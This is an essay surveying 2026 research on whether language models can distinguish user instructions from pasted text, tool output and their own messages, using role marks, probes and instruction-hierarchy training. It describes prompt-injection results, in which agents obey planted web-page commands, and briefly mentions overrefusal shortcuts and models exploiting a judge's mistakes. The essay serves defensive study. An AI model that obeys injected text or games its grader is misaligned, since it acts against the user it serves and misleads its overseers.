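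Asking a person to rank the AI's actions would not remove the difficulty, because she can't foresee all their effects. She may also lack the concepts to understand some of them, as a premodern thinker would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering. Her behaviour also doesn't show whether she cares about things she can't influence. For example, she may hope that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even though none of her choices depends on it.

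Some of her variables may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If ghosts mattered little to her, an AI could reasonably do nothing for them. But if she is honest and kind to her family mainly for the sake of her ancestors' ghosts, she might not know what she would value without them. An AI that used her model of the world would share its mistakes, but a more accurate model might contain nothing that matches what she cares about.

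Wentworth thinks some concepts avoid this problem. "Tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree reveals something about others. If "what the operator told me to do" is a similar pattern, a system that predicts the world well might learn it without anyone defining a channel. Language models are one way to test this.

### The role mark as a keyboard

A language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The sequence may contain a developer's rules, a user's request, a web page, and the model's own replies and reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers began dividing this sequence into parts. People used to type labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" so that a model would answer a question instead of adding another one. Developers later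 replaced these labels with marks that software inserts and users can't control.

Each mark assigns a role to the text it encloses. Text from the person has the user role, and material such as web pages has the tool role. The developer's rules, the model's replies and, in some models, its reasoning also have roles. Training teaches the model to treat user text as instructions and tool text only as information.

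For a language model, the role mark therefore serves as the keyboard and has the same faults. When a user pastes a colleague's paragraph into her message, that paragraph carries the user mark. A request she sends by email may carry the tool mark if the model reads it through an email program.

A system with common sense would treat the mark as evidence and consider how the text got there. The content should count for more than the mark when the user's cat types in her message box, and for less when a web page contains a sentence that reads like a command from her. A model that always trusted one over the other would get one of these cases wrong.

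### A remark typed under a pasted paragraph

Nobody seems to have published a test of how language models treat a cat's typing or other garbled keystrokes. The closest experiment is in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026). In it, a user asks a model to edit some text, pastes the text, and then types a casual remark underneath. The whole message carries the user mark, so the model has to work out where the pasted text ends. Panthi and colleagues counted an error if the meaning of the remark appeared in the edited text.

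They built 300 examples from prose, scientific writing, technical posts and code, and tested 20 models on several versions of each. The table gives the percentage of errors for three leading models, released between February and July 2026, and for the models with the lowest and highest error rates on the basic version.

| Model | Remark on the next line | Blank line before it | Marks around the pasted text | Marks and an instruction | Remark that suits the text |
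|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | 32.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7 | 72.3 | 35.3 | 0.3 | 60.0 |

The first column gives Shah some support. When nothing marked the end of the pasted text, the three leading models kept the remark separate from it in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of cases. But a small, older model had the lowest error rate, and error rates across the 20 models didn't consistently follow size or capability. This is evidence that greater capability alone doesn't make a system better at recognising whose words are whose.

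The errors also depended heavily on the type of text. Four of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, made errors in 86 to 98 per cent of short prose edits but at most 2 per cent of code edits. These figures combine the versions with and without a blank line. In one technical post, DeepSeek V4 Pro worked a remark about having hardly slept into the question, so that its author was undecided after a bad night. Such a remark stands out more in a program than in a paragraph.

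When Panthi and colleagues replaced the casual remarks under code with remarks written as code comments, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate on code rose from 0 to 81 per cent. The model had therefore probably avoided errors by detecting that the casual remarks didn't fit, much as PawSense detects that a cat's typing doesn't look human. Comparing the two kinds of remark isn't quite fair to the model, since the new ones also differed in meaning, and a human editor might well assume that a code comment belonged to the code.

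Adding marks around the pasted text significantly reduced errors in 19 of the 20 models, while a blank line significantly reduced them in none. Also instructing the models to leave out anything outside the marks eliminated detected errors in ten models. But with that instruction, 16 of 50 Python programs edited by Claude Opus 4.8 were no longer valid code, compared with none when there was no remark. Half of the invalid programs became valid again once the researchers removed marks that the model had copied into them.

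So a better channel helped more than the models' understanding did, which supports Wentworth's view. Since September 2026, the chat box of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has marked pasted text that is longer than 800 characters or has more than two line breaks. Panthi and colleagues calculate that this rule would leave a third of their examples unmarked. Marking pasted text also can't help if somebody writes the entire message elsewhere and pastes it in.

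All these figures come from constructed messages, with casual remarks drawn from a pool of only 24. The automatic scoring may also have missed some paraphrases. The study therefore shows that the mistake is easy to produce, but not how often people encounter it.

### Text that sounds like the user

Models can also make the reverse mistake and treat text from a document as the user's. To study this, Ye and colleagues built probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on the same web text enclosed in five different role marks, so the probes had to learn the effect of the marks and not the style of the text.

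The researchers then enclosed the users' messages from 200 real conversations in tool marks. According to the probes, the average probability that a token was user text was still 76 to 88 per cent in the four open models they tested, and the probability that it was tool text never exceeded 20 per cent. If the marks determined how the models represented the text, the probes should have classified almost none of it as user text.

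The same thing happened with a model's own reasoning. In a short conversation about gardening, the probe identified the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent. The average was 83 per cent without role marks and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was marked as user text. Ye and colleagues also found that text was more likely to register as the user's if it included a statement that it came from the user.

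This complicates both sides' arguments. Wentworth worried about a system that would define a person's input as whatever came through the keyboard, or here whatever carried the mark. These models instead infer who is speaking from the text itself, as Shah's assistant would, but they appear to rely on style and other clues that anybody can imitate. A human assistant who read a command on a website wouldn't attribute it to his employer just because it sounded like her.

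The models' internal confusion predicted their behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarised a web page that contained the same planted command, introduced in different ways. Agents carried out the command 2 per cent of the time when it registered least strongly as user text and 70 per cent when it registered most strongly. But planted commands often fail. In a separate test, a standard version succeeded 26 per cent of the time with one model and at most 2 per cent with the others.

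Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to training on familiar attacks. They think the models recognise suspicious requests but not who made them. A model could therefore reject an unusual but genuine request from the user, the filtering error in Wentworth's third example. They probed only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so larger models may represent roles differently.

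A theoretical paper, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), argues that the difficulty arises because these models process all text together. Its experiment compared the internal activity produced by instructions and by user text in Llama 3.1 8B. On a statistical measure, the difference between the two was 0.61 at the start and 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank through the three later layers measured. The result fits the theory, but it comes from one small model, and the two sets of text differed in content as well as source.

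### Whether models recognise their own messages

An agent that keeps notes also has to distinguish its own words from the user's, or it might mistake one of its own notes for her consent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested 25 open models from 14 developers by placing the same text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, so that only the role mark changed.

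In 13 models, the internal activity clearly distinguished the assistant version from the other two. When asked who had written the message, seven of these 13 recognised the one marked as their own. For example, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for that message and at most 0.07 for the others. The remaining 12 models showed neither ability, and letting those with a reasoning mode reason first did not help.

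These results are consistent with the finding that style can outweigh marks. Li and colleagues kept the text identical, so the mark was the only clue, whereas Ye and colleagues tested text whose style conflicted with its mark. Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both models could use the mark to recognise their own messages after reasoning, but when the mark and style conflicted, their representation of a text's role mostly followed the style.

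Recognition had almost no relation to published scores on a test of graduate-level science questions (a correlation of 0.07 across 16 models), though it was somewhat more common in models with more parameters. As with the pasted text, models don't seem to gain this skill just by becoming more capable in general, which counts against the simplest version of Shah's prediction. However, Li and colleagues did not measure how often a model in ordinary use mistakes its own words for a user's instruction.

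The text didn't have to come from the model, so answering "you" meant reading the assistant mark correctly. The models that passed may not have recognised their writing the way a person recognises her handwriting. If software put the assistant mark on a user's message, these models might well claim that message too.

The researchers also edited the internal activity that distinguishes a model's own messages. In six models, including one they tested in two modes, removing this signal from the model's own message reduced the rate of "you" to at most 0.07. Adding it to a user's message made every model more likely to claim that message as its own, though the size of the effect varied widely. So even when a model keeps track of who wrote what, the record is a physical state inside the machine that something else can alter.

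### Training models to separate their sources

Developers have tried to make the marks harder to ignore. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds information about the source to every token. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the design computes

E(token) + E(source level),

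so that a word from a web page enters the network with different numbers from the same word typed by the user. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes another design, which places instructions and data in separate blocks with their own identifiers. The model learns to act only when an explicit call names both the instruction and the data it applies to. Both designs improve the channel and leave less to common sense.

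Another approach is to train models on conflicts between sources, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI did with GPT-5-Mini in *IH-Challenge* (2026). They ranked the sources, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. The model should start with the responses that the highest source permits and narrow them down with each lower source in turn, ignoring any instruction that would leave no permitted response. For example, if the system message requires an answer in English and the user asks for a poem, the model should write an English poem. If the user asks for a poem in French, the model should ignore the request for French.

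During training, a second model wrote, tested and revised messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. Across 16 tests, the average share of responses that respected the ranking rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against people who adapted their attempts to the model, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. The model became slightly worse as a conversational assistant. The share of comparisons in which its answers were better than those of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

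The gains support Shah's expectation that training on instructions can improve how a system interprets them, including in situations it wasn't trained on. But Guo and colleagues also designed the training with the problem with labels in mind. They had short computer programs grade the responses, because a model trained against another language model's judgements may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also anticipated that a model trained to protect passwords might learn to refuse whenever it saw one, so they were able to correct this shortcut by including harmless requests that only looked forbidden. Performance on such requests rose from 79 to 100 per cent.

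The training data may have other gaps. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) notes that existing sets lack conflicts in which two sources ask for entirely different tasks, and adds 9,544 examples.

This kind of training teaches a model which source should prevail, on the assumption that the role marks identify the sources correctly. A model that followed the ranking perfectly would reject a command from a web page that conflicted with the user's request. But if the user's son typed a request at her computer, the software would mark it as hers, and the model would give it her authority.
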